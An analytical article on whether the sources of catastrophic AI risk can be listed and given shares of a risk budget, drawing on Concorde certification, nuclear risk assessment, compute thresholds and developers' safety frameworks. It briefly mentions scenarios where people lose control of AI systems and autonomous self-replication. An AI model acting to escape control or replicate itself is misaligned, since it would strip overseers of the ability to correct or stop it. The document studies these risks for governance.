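# Whether the sources of catastrophic AI risk can be listed for risk budgeting

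## What a risk budget is and why it needs a list of sources

A risk budget is a maximum for the total risk from all sources over a stated period, such as a year or an hour of flight. Whoever sets the budget divides the total among the sources, and the risk from each source must stay within its share. British aviation regulators divided a total in this way in the 1960s. Researchers have since proposed budgets for artificial intelligence, where the feared events include an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure or the acquisition of a biological weapon.

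Dividing a total risk budget requires a list of the sources of risk, or at least a ceiling on how many there can be. An aircraft manufacturer can list them from a finished design. For AI, the candidates are models, altered versions of those models, copies on private machines, the software that lets a model take actions, and the ways people use all of these. It is far from obvious that anyone can list them well enough to assign each a share of the budget.

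### Hazards, sources and shares

In safety engineering, a hazard is a source of risk and a harm is the bad outcome that follows from it. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) adopt this usage in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They take their definition of risk, the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which underlies many product-safety standards. They insist that a model's capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves. A high score on a hacking test describes the hazard. To turn it into an estimate of risk, somebody must add who would use the model, against which targets, and how the attack would lead to damage.

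A regulator who wants to enforce a limit needs something more definite than a hazard. For example, the ability to find unknown security flaws is a hazard, while a particular model that has this ability, and that somebody built and somebody runs, is a hazard source. A hazard source is something whose existence or use can lead to a catastrophe and to which part of the total risk can be assigned. That part is its share, and dividing a budget into shares is called apportionment.

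Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, offer a workable definition of "catastrophe". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. Once severity is fixed, a risk budget only has to limit probability. For example, using an invented figure, it could allow "at most a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of any such event".

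AI has five kinds of hazard source. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in late 2026. A derivative is a model made by further training, merging or compressing an existing one. An open-weight copy is a download of a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who holds the weights can run or alter the model without asking anyone. A scaffold is the software around a model (prompts, tools, memory, control loop) that turns it into a working system. A deployment is one such system that a particular operator uses in a particular setting, such as a coding agent inside a bank.

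The last four kinds matter because a model's risk depends on who has access to it. In their model of cyber harm, Anterola and colleagues set the AI-enabled harm from a model behind a public API at 1. Restricted access scores below 1, and open weights can score above 1 because people can copy the model, fine-tune it, strip its safety layers and build it into autonomous tools.

### One hundred failure conditions

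The division that AI writers cite most readily comes from aircraft certification. The US Federal Aviation Administration recounts its history in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how manufacturers can show that aircraft systems are safe enough. While certifying Concorde in the 1960s, the British Civil Aviation Authority put the rate of severe accidents on the order of one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that 10 percent of them came from the design of aircraft systems. All systems together therefore had a risk budget of $10^{-7}$ per flight hour, meaning they should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

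The authority then found that analysing every hazard, to make sure that the probabilities stayed below $10^{-7}$ collectively, was "an onerous and somewhat impractical task". So it took a shortcut. It assumed that an aircraft had no more than one hundred failure conditions of a catastrophic kind and gave each of them an equal share:

$$\frac{10^{-7}\ \text{per flight hour}}{100\ \text{failure conditions}} = 10^{-9}\ \text{per flight hour for each}$$

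A failure condition is a state of the airplane, such as an unrecoverable loss of control. The FAA calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane.

The hundred conditions were never counted. The FAA writes that the number was "assumed" and calls the conditions "theoretical". *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021), an article for the International Federation of Airworthiness, also introduces the number with "assuming", but its derivation starts differently. It begins with roughly four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, which gives four per 10 million for aircraft systems, and says regulators tightened that to one per 10 million because an objective should improve safety. So $10^{-7}$ was a fourfold improvement in Vincent's account, whereas in the FAA's it was about the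 rate at which systems already caused accidents. The two accounts agree on the hundred and on the result.

The assumed number of conditions only had to be at least as high as the actual number. With 40 conditions, each within its share, the total would be at most $4 \times 10^{-8}$, which is within the budget. With 300, it could reach $3 \times 10^{-7}$, three times the budget, even if each condition stayed within its share. The guess was tolerable because a manufacturer identifies a design's failure conditions before certification by going through its functions, and Vincent notes that only a few conditions can be catastrophic at the level of the whole aircraft.

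The FAA requires more than a calculated probability of $10^{-9}$. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, whatever its probability, and a low calculated probability does not help an applicant if experience indicates that the condition can occur. The agency also states that its probability values are not accident-rate goals. Its present objectives for catastrophic conditions apply to each condition separately and do not limit their total probability, although the $10^{-9}$ figure began as a share of an overall budget.

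### Why the shares add up

Dividing a total in this way is legitimate because of a short piece of probability theory. Number the sources from 1 to $N$, and let $A_i$ be the event that source $i$ causes a catastrophe during the budget period. Then

$$P(A_1 \cup A_2 \cup \dots \cup A_N) \le P(A_1) + P(A_2) + \dots + P(A_N).$$

The left side is the chance that at least one source causes a catastrophe. The right side adds up the individual chances, so it counts an outcome twice if two sources each cause a catastrophe. The sum can therefore overstate the true chance but never understate it. If a regulator picks shares $b_1, \dots, b_N$ that sum to no more than the budget $B$, and each source's chance stays below its share, the total chance of a catastrophe stays below $B$.

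If ten sources each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, their chances add up to 1 percent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.996 percent if the sources are independent, and 0.1 percent if a common flaw makes them all fail together or not at all. The sum is an upper bound in both cases, so it can be used without knowing which case applies. This is very useful for AI, where thousands of copies of one model share all its flaws.

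The FAA applies the same reasoning one level down, to the combinations of faults that can cause a single failure condition. In one worked example, seven combinations can cause the condition, and their probabilities must sum to something on the order of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour or less. Several combinations share a fault, so they are not independent. Their probabilities sum to about $2.2 \times 10^{-9}$ for a flight of two and a half hours, or roughly $0.9 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour, so the condition meets that criterion.

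A budget can also limit expected harm, which is probability multiplied by damage, instead of probability alone. The sum is then exact, again without any assumption about dependence. Anterola and colleagues estimate cyber harm this way. For each path of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year, the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, and add up the results.

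The method therefore still works when the sources depend on one another, but it fails when a source is missing from the list. If the list has ten entries and the world has eleven sources, the sum on the right lacks a term and no longer bounds the total risk. Apportionment needs either a closed list, one that leaves out nothing that matters and does not grow during the budget period, or a ceiling on the number of sources that is as trustworthy as the hundred was for Concorde. The sum also leaves out harm that arises only from several sources together. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the example of somebody who uses two models with slightly different capabilities together to do more harm than either allows alone.

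### How developers and laws limit AI risk now

Limits on AI apply to one model at a time, and mostly to what the model can do. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) drew the distinction between risk thresholds and capability thresholds that later writers have relied on. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, the chance of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, beyond which the developer has to add safeguards. They treated training compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model, only as a first filter.

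They preferred risk thresholds in principle, because these would tie a company's conduct to what society cares about and make it harder to rationalize a finished model's risk as acceptable. But they called risk estimates highly unreliable, and companies would be tempted to produce low ones. They therefore advised companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. At the time, companies did not appear to have any risk thresholds.

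Their argument assumes that the risk could largely stem from a small number of decisions by frontier companies, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. If that is right, the list of things to budget for is short. But a threshold for each decision would still not cap the total risk. One of their illustrations is a company that accepts a 0.01 percent increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. If that means 0.01 percentage points, fifty such releases could together add half a percentage point, with every company inside its limit. GovAI has the same worry about companies that judge a model only by the risk it adds beyond that of models competitors have already released, because each increase may look acceptable while the total grows.

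By 2026 the frameworks were more detailed but still had this shape. Anterola and colleagues compared three developers' wording on cyber risk. Google DeepMind's threshold comes closest to a risk threshold because it refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", though without defining "severe" numerically. OpenAI's two thresholds, High and Critical, both describe abilities. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. Anterola and colleagues also cite a count by the evaluation organisation METR, which found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* cautions that each policy reflects a distinct approach. The policies also vary in quality. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment of twelve developers, a company that adopted every leading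 practice of its peers would score 54 percent, triple the median.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is an example of this type of limit. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company designated the model as its first at the Critical level because, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The designation triggered stronger safeguards for that model but did not reduce the risk allowed for any other model, at OpenAI or elsewhere.

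Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework behind those levels. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model may move from research to internal use and from there to public release. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman have also proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross one. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they left open how anyone would enforce the limits. These measures all check individual models against thresholds and do not add up the risk across models.

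The laws do not add them up either. The definition in SB 53 and RAISE sets a severity but no probability. Anterola and colleagues point out that California can penalise a developer under SB 53 only for breaking the developer's own framework, not for failing to meet a minimum standard common to all developers. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk model by model, when training compute exceeds a threshold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes a related criticism of both laws and company frameworks, which it says put duties on developers whose models grow more capable but hardly address who can use those models downstream. Derivatives, copies, scaffolds and most deployments are downstream.

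### Has anyone divided a total for AI?

A short search found no law, developer framework or paper that sets a total for catastrophic AI risk and divides it among the sources, though one may exist. Several proposals do part of this.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) come closest to describing a risk budget for AI, in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. They define risk tolerance as the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, and call it a budget that developers may "spend". They think regulators should in principle set it. A developer would divide the budget among capabilities, so one that focuses on coding might reserve a larger part for cyber misuse.

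The total risk budget still has to be divided between developers, because it covers society as a whole while each company takes its own risks. One of the sample tolerances is a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. If five developers each took that 10 percent as their own allowance, the combined chance would be about 41 percent if their risks were independent, and could be as high as 50 percent otherwise.

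They also misstate the aviation standard, presenting one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours as the frequency that the FAA accepts. According to the FAA's own history, that figure is the share allotted to a single failure condition, and the total behind it was a hundred times larger. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) similarly uses aviation's figure for one failure condition as the total for an AI system. It proposes certifying an automatic emergency-braking system by dividing a budget of $10^{-9}$ failures per operating hour among the system's failure modes, weighted by how often the vehicle meets each situation. The arithmetic is sound, and the budget is stricter than the aviation total, but the list covers the failure modes of only one product.

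*CENTRY* (2026) also has a true sum, in which the total allowable risk is the budget for datasets plus the budgets for hardware and models. The estimate of how much of each budget has been used changes over time. This too is a budget for one organisation's system. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a 2026 proposal modelled on bank regulation, looks across the industry. It multiplies a model's effective training compute by a factor for autonomy and a factor for reach, both relative to the most extreme systems in the sector, and uses the resulting score to set safety buffers for the deployment. The buffers grow with the score, but no fixed total limits their number.

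In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long called for halting frontier development, asks developers to estimate the total risk to society from a given approach and stop if it exceeds the expected benefits. MIRI does not ask them to divide that total among sources. It also doubts the lists of worrying scenarios that developers now work from, because they leave out whatever nobody has thought of.

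The blog post *marginal risk is bs*, which argues against judging a company only by the risk it adds, gives a simple example of dividing risk by the number of sources. It puts the number of frontier developers at three to ten, "depending on how you count", so naively one developer's share of the risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. An equal share of a 1-in-1,000 budget would then be between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 10,000. Even this range is for companies, which are much easier to count than models.

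## What makes a list of sources closed

Frontier developers are easy to count because each one is a registered company with a name, an address and directors who have to answer letters. Models, copies and deployments have no register of this kind. A regulator who wants to give each of them a share of a risk budget needs a list that meets five conditions:

1. Completeness: the list leaves out nothing that matters.
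2. No overlap: no two entries cover the same source.
3. Identity: a rule settles whether two things are one source or two.
4. Stability: the list does not grow during the budget period.
5. Control: someone can hold each entry to its share.

A list of sources is closed if it is complete and stable, but a closed list can still be useless for budgeting. A complete list of Iceland's active volcanoes would hardly grow within a year, but a regulator could not hold each volcano to a share of a risk budget.

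### A list that works: power reactors

The commercial power reactors of the United States meet all five conditions. Nobody may operate one without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and a power reactor is too large to run in secret, so the register of licences is complete. Each reactor has its own licence, so a site with two reactors has two entries, and the site and its owner are not listed separately. Construction takes years and the NRC supervises it, so at the start of each year the agency knows every reactor that could start up that year. Every licence has a holder, whom the agency can fine or order to shut the reactor down.

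A risk budget is easy to divide over this list. Suppose, as an invented example, that the country accepted a 1 percent chance per year of a severe accident at any of its power reactors. Fewer than a hundred are in operation, so each could be given a hundredth of the budget, or a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, with a few shares left for new plants.

The list of reactors is closed mainly because of licensing. Reactors are conspicuous, but legislators and officials chose to require one licence per reactor and advance notice, and to create the power to close a plant. Whether the list is complete also depends on the question. It omits research reactors, naval reactors and every reactor in Canada, so it would be the wrong list for a budget that covered any reactor accident harmful to Americans.

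### Which conditions can give way

Few lists of AI sources will look like the reactor register, so it matters which of the five a regulator can do without.

Whether a list is complete depends on which sources "matter", and this has to be judged for the omitted sources as a group. Suppose a regulator leaves out every source whose own risk is negligible, such as one chance in 10 million per year. If the budget is 1 in 1,000 per year, each of these sources uses only a ten-thousandth of it, but 10,000 of them together could use all of it. AI models can easily have that many copies and deployments.

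That test also offers a substitute for completeness. Let $R$ be an upper limit on the chance that anything missing from the list causes a catastrophe. If the listed sources keep within their shares $b_1, \dots, b_N$, then

$$P(\text{any catastrophe}) \le b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_N + R.$$

The regulator can hand out $B - R$ instead of the whole budget $B$, keeping a residual share $R$ for sources missing from the list. The total still stays within $B$ without anyone naming those sources, but someone has to justify the size of $R$ with evidence about them.

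Overlap between sources does much less damage. If a coding agent inside a bank brought down a payment network, that one event would belong to three hazard sources: the model, the scaffold around it and the bank's use of it. Adding up the chances for each source counts the event three times, so the sum overestimates the risk, which is the safer error.

Listing a source twice wastes budget. If a list of ten models includes each model twice by mistake, each of the twenty entries gets a share of $B/20$. A model that must stay within one share gets half of what it could have had, and the total is at most $B/2$. Even if a developer notices the mistake and claims both shares for its model, the total stays within $B$.

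Some overlap between entries is useful because it can bring harm that requires two models back into the sum. A regulator can arrange this by defining each entry's event more broadly, as "this source contributes to a catastrophe". An attack that uses two models then falls under both entries, and the sum includes it twice. But nobody can estimate one model's risk under this definition without knowing which other models an attacker could get.

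A regulator needs a rule for what counts as one source. Suppose a risk budget of 1 in 1,000 is split equally among the sources, and there are two equally capable models, one running as a single copy and the other as a thousand copies. If identical weights count as one source, the list has two entries, and each model gets half the budget. If every running copy counts as a source, the list has 1,001 entries, and the second model gets 99.9 percent of the budget. The first model's share falls from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in a million, although the models and the number of copies are the same.

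Both rules give a valid bound, and a regulator could defend either. Without a rule for what counts as one source, though, the number of sources is undefined, and a ceiling such as "at most 1,000" is meaningless. The rule also has to resist gaming. If every entry gets an equal share of the risk budget, a developer gains by turning one model into two. Under a rule based on product names, it could do this by announcing a second name. A rule based on weights would require a second set of weights, but a few minutes of extra training can produce one.

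The list needs to be stable because dividing the whole budget equally among the current sources leaves nothing for later ones. If ten models each hold a tenth of the budget, an eleventh that appears in June has no share. A ceiling on the number of sources can replace the list of names. The regulator divides the budget by the ceiling, hands out shares as sources arrive and refuses new sources once the shares run out. The assumed hundred failure conditions for Concorde worked this way, and its certifiers never needed to name all hundred. The ceiling must be enforced by either a physical limit or an authority that can refuse new sources.

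Whether a list grows also depends on the length of the budget period. A list of reactors barely changes in a year, while a list of AI models may stay the same for only a week. A regulator could therefore budget by the week, allocating a fifty-second of the annual risk budget each time. It would then have to assess every new source and set new shares within days, or let sources run before assessing them.

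Copies of open-weight models on private computers are the hardest sources to control. The regulator may know roughly how many copies exist and may even have an estimate of their risk, but it has nobody to assign a limit to. If their combined risk is at most $u$, it can still subtract $u$ from the budget $B$ and divide the rest among the sources it can control. This works as long as $u$ is small and somebody can justify the estimate. If $u$ exceeds $B$, limits on the other sources cannot bring the estimated total within the budget.

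### A list of sources and a list of ways to fail

The reactor register shows the NRC which reactors exist, but not how each one might fail. Checking that a reactor stays within its share of the risk requires an estimate of its chance of a severe accident. That estimate depends on a second list, of the ways harm can come about: a pipe may break, the power supply may fail, or an operator may switch off the wrong pump. Concorde's hundred failure conditions belonged to this second type of list, because they were ways for one aircraft to fail, and the number of aircraft did not affect how the risk was divided.

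The two lists connect through a second sum. If analysts have found $m$ pathways by which source $i$ could cause a catastrophe, with chances $p_{i1}, \dots, p_{im}$, then

$$P(A_i) \le p_{i1} + p_{i2} + \dots + p_{im} + r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the chance of a catastrophe by a pathway that nobody has listed. Comparing only the listed pathways with the share $b_i$ amounts to setting $r_i$ to zero. A regulator can have a perfect register, find that every licence holder is within its share and still exceed the budget.

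### Completeness in nuclear risk assessment

Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem, which they call completeness, for half a century. Their main tool is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which breaks a possible accident into events, gives each a probability and combines the probabilities. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and branches on whether each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could produce it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls the NRC's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) the first large-scale application of both methods.

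Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, directed the study with Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor. It took three years and cost $3 million. According to an NRC history, some officials wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe by comparing meltdowns with other catastrophes. Rasmussen's team took the method much further than anyone had before, but it had little data, and no meltdown of the kind it was estimating had ever happened. The study's executive summary still presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the calculations supported.

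After strong criticism, the NRC set up an outside review in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues published their findings in 1978 in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. According to the NRC, the group praised the methodology but called some of the calculations "indefensible". The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the American utilities, had also reviewed the study and agreed with Lewis on most issues, but not on the numbers. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, EPRI argued that the study's results were probably pessimistic and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

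Such a factor is useful if the analysts have misjudged the probability of an accident they know about. It is much harder to justify for accident sequences that nobody has included in a tree, because those sequences have no failure rates to re-examine, and studying the existing trees more closely will not reveal how many are missing.

The NRC's later guidance distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that come from limited knowledge. Parameter uncertainty concerns the input numbers, such as how often a pump fails to start. Model uncertainty concerns whether the analysts have described a process correctly. Completeness uncertainty concerns what the analysis leaves out. A draft of the guidance mentions two sorts of omission: phenomena that nobody has recognised, and factors that analysts know about but have no agreed method for handling.

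More data can narrow parameter uncertainty, and analysts can compare rival models, but neither helps with a phenomenon that nobody has recognised. For completeness uncertainty, the 2009 edition of the NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* recommends considering measures such as a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action. The regulator thus expects surprises and tries to notice them early. The 2017 revision (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) was still the latest edition on the agency's website in August 2026.

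This approach suits a fleet with a long history better than a new design. *A Note on Probability Quantification for Protective System Efficacy Analysis* (2022) objects to American legislation that favours PRA in licensing advanced reactors. It argues that PRA ignores unknown failure modes, which is especially worrying where operating experience is limited. Designers have long dealt with such modes in other ways, including stress tests and several layers of protection, so that an unforeseen failure in one layer does not become a disaster. The NRC also has procedures for quickly telling the industry about newly discovered failure mechanisms.

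Operating experience matters so much because it covers both listed and unlisted pathways. If accidents occur at a constant rate and a fleet has run for $n$ reactor-years without one, we can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about $3/n$. For a hundred reactors over ten years, that bound is 3 in 1,000 per reactor-year. This is thirty times higher than the share of 1 in 10,000 in the invented budget above, which would take 30,000 accident-free reactor-years to support. Advanced reactors and frontier models both start with no operating experience, and a developer may replace a frontier model within months.

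### Listing the ways AI could cause harm

The case for PRA in nuclear power assumes that engineers can identify most failure modes in advance. Jackson and colleagues doubt that this holds for AI systems, which have general abilities and work in open-ended settings. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, traced the difficulty to the lack of a defined operating envelope, meaning a specification of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Without one, a general-purpose model has so many applications that its risk is intractable to assess.

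Khlaaf's remedy comes from self-driving vehicles, whose developers describe an operational design domain, the specific conditions the system is built for, and assess the hazards within it. Doing the same for other AI systems would shorten the list of pathways by restricting how the systems are used. This could work for a coding agent that a bank controls, but it does little for an open-weight model, because its users choose the conditions themselves.

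Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the position that it is "impossible to enumerate all the ways AI could cause harm". Instead, they organise the space of hazards and sample it. Their taxonomy has four broad categories:

- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in biology
- affordances, such as access to the internet
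- impact domains, the parts of society or nature that could suffer

Each category divides into groups and then into aspects, with clusters of hazards and single hazards below them. The upper levels are meant to give broad coverage. The authors describe the hazards at the bottom as illustrative and expect assessors to add their own.

For each aspect, an assessor asks what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed fixed. This includes harm from a system that does something dangerous well and harm from one that fails at something useful. More thorough assessments also consider pairs of aspects, because some, such as cybersecurity knowledge and privileged access to a network, may be far more dangerous together. The assessor then gives each scenario a severity level from 1 to 6 and a likelihood level from 0 to 8. The likelihood levels are bands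 of odds spaced orders of magnitude apart.

The categories overlap on purpose, to avoid missing a hazard. This is also the right choice for a budget, because counting a hazard twice is safe, unlike omitting it. The workbook's method of combining results is less suitable. For each group of aspects, it reports the highest risk level among the scenarios, and the overall figure is the highest of those. This keeps the worst scenario visible but doesn't limit the total risk. For example, if ten scenarios each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the maximum is 1 in 10,000, but the combined risk could reach 1 in 1,000.

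The workbook also counts how many scenarios fall into each combination of severity and likelihood. A regulator could therefore add up the upper ends of the likelihood bands to get a sum that covers every scenario the assessors wrote down. This would be a loose upper bound because the bands are wide. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample buffer for pathways that nobody has foreseen, but they do not give its size. They also state that their method cannot guarantee safety or fully address unknown unknowns.

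In 2026 Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They write that anyone who models AI risk has to choose a narrow subset of scenarios, and that the model may systematically underestimate the total risk if these cover only a fraction of the possibilities. They conclude that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds. A lower bound can still help to compare safeguards or find the most dangerous pathway, but it is poorly suited to setting thresholds. Enforcing a share $b_i$ requires knowing that the risk is at most $b_i$, which a lower bound cannot show.

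There is no agreed test for when a set of scenarios is large enough, according to the workshop paper. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has established catalogues of attack techniques. Coverage is worse for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because there are no historical cases to start from.

An incomplete risk model can still overestimate the total risk, because overestimates of the listed pathways can outweigh the missing ones. EPRI defended the reactor study on the grounds that its numbers were pessimistic. But Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models treat the steps of an attack as independent, which often makes the estimate too low. An AI model that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at evading detection. If an attack needs three steps that each have a 10 percent chance of success, its chance of success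 is 0.1 percent if the steps are independent and 10 percent if they succeed or fail together. So multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a pathway, unlike adding up the risks from different sources, is safe only if the steps are independent.

According to the workshop paper, analysts can check a flood model against flood records, but they cannot check AI risk models this way because the catastrophes those models are meant to anticipate have not occurred. The paper's finding about lower bounds is an expert judgement, and nobody has measured how much the models miss.

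Developers could still look for risks that their lists leave out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published frameworks of twelve developers from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria, taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion covers the identification of unknown risks, for example through open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model without a fixed list of dangers to look for. Every company scored between 0 and 10 percent on it, and 10 percent means that the framework barely mentions the subject. Amazon and G42 indicate that red teaming may turn up new risks, and NVIDIA writes that it may test for "emerging risks", but none describes a process for finding new categories of risk.

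Most of the companies monitor two to four kinds of risk, usually including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and few explain what they exclude. Cohere, an exception, says it leaves out autonomous self-replication, among other things, because research on how likely such abilities are to cause harm is still immature. Applying that reasoning to a risk budget would mean giving a poorly understood danger a share of zero without checking whether its risk stays at zero.

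These scores measure published promises, and a company may do more than it promises. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper, but Stelling and colleagues counted only what was in its framework. They assessed version 2.2, which predates version 3.0. The AI studies here are also less independent than they look, since Murray and Papadatos worked on both the workshop paper and the assessment of the frameworks, and Wisakanto co-wrote the workshop paper. Even so, anyone can check the low scores against the frameworks, because the researchers published the passages and reasoning behind each score.

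## Counting frontier models, released and unreleased

A regulator could try to list AI systems even if nobody can list every way they could cause a catastrophe. Frontier models are the obvious place to start because few companies can afford to train one, a training run occupies a large data centre for weeks or months, and a developer knows which models it has trained. In these respects, frontier models resemble power reactors more than derivatives, copies, scaffolds or deployments do.

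A frontier model is harder to recognise than a reactor because it is a file of numbers that looks much like any other model. The regulator therefore needs a test for which models belong on the list. Legislators have mostly chosen training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

### Training compute as the test

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. American rules have generally set the threshold at $10^{26}$ FLOP. Examples are California's SB 53 and the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training took about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ for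 xAI's Grok-3.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that compute is appealing because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into one number, which a provider can estimate fairly easily. The Commission also calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". A provider may therefore argue that its model is harmless despite exceeding $10^{25}$ FLOP, and the Commission may designate a model below that threshold. The Commission can thus remove models from the list or add them, but only if it knows about them.

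A fixed compute threshold misses stronger models every year, partly because algorithms improve and developers can get the same abilities from less compute. Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro after Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but Epoch estimates that the newer model took $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, against $5.0 \times 10^{25}$ for the older one. Inflection, a smaller developer, reported that Inflection-2.5 took 40 percent of GPT-4's compute. Using Epoch's figure for GPT-4, that comes to $8.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just below the EU threshold. Epoch listed the model anyway, because it outperformed a predecessor that Inflection had reported training with $10^{25}$ FLOP.

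Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a model is above the compute threshold. Epoch found 33 publicly disclosed models that it thought were above $10^{25}$ FLOP. It has high-precision estimates for nine of them and low-precision estimates for fourteen. It labels the other ten speculative and gives no figure for eight of those. When a developer published too little, Epoch often inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models with known compute. If the estimate for Gemini 1.5 Pro were too high by that factor, the model would be below the threshold. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models were above it.

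The method does not work for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do much of their computing while answering. Epoch's list ends in mid-2025, and no outside estimate of training compute appears to exist for the closed models of 2026. The lack of estimates matters mainly for the smaller models that companies sell beside their flagships, since nobody doubts that a flagship such as GPT-6 Astra is above $10^{25}$. Epoch thought o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below that threshold, but it based this only on their small size.

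### What counts as training

A developer's figure for a model's training compute depends on what the developer counts. Suppose a model's final training run used $0.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer also used $0.4 \times 10^{25}$ on a teacher model, whose answers served as training data, and $0.3 \times 10^{25}$ on runs that it abandoned. The final run alone is below the EU line of $10^{25}$ FLOP. Adding the teacher brings the total to $1.1 \times 10^{25}$, and adding the abandoned runs as well brings it to $1.4 \times 10^{25}$.

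Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for the broadest count, because developers would otherwise move work into whatever category is exempt. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for recommending that companies leave out discarded branches and count only end-to-end training. They would exempt work done purely to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, because counting it would discourage it. They would also exempt open resources that a developer downloads for free, partly because the compute used to make them is often impossible to trace.

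The exemption for open resources creates a loophole. A company could publish a half-trained model, download it again and count only the remaining training compute. Casper and colleagues suggest counting anything the same developer released openly in roughly the previous six months, and treating formal partners as a single developer. Even then, two models with the same total compute can fall on different sides of the threshold if one company trained its model from scratch and the other started from an unaffiliated developer's open weights.

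The EU's rules on which compute counts are fairly broad. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, they include pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) adds that when a developer distils or compresses a larger model into a smaller one, the larger model's compute also counts towards the smaller one's total. This closes the teacher-model loophole, but it puts small and fairly weak models on the same side of the threshold as the larger models they came from.

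The accounting also affects how many entries a family of models gets. In an earlier set of answers about the Act, the European Commission wrote that stages in a model's development are not different models. Epoch likewise counts training runs and ignores variants built on the same run. It treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. Casper and colleagues instead describe R1 as the teacher that made V3 cheap. If both accounts are right, versions of each model helped produce the other, and no rule based on which model was derived from which would separate them cleanly. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or model families instead of single models.

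### A forecast to 2028

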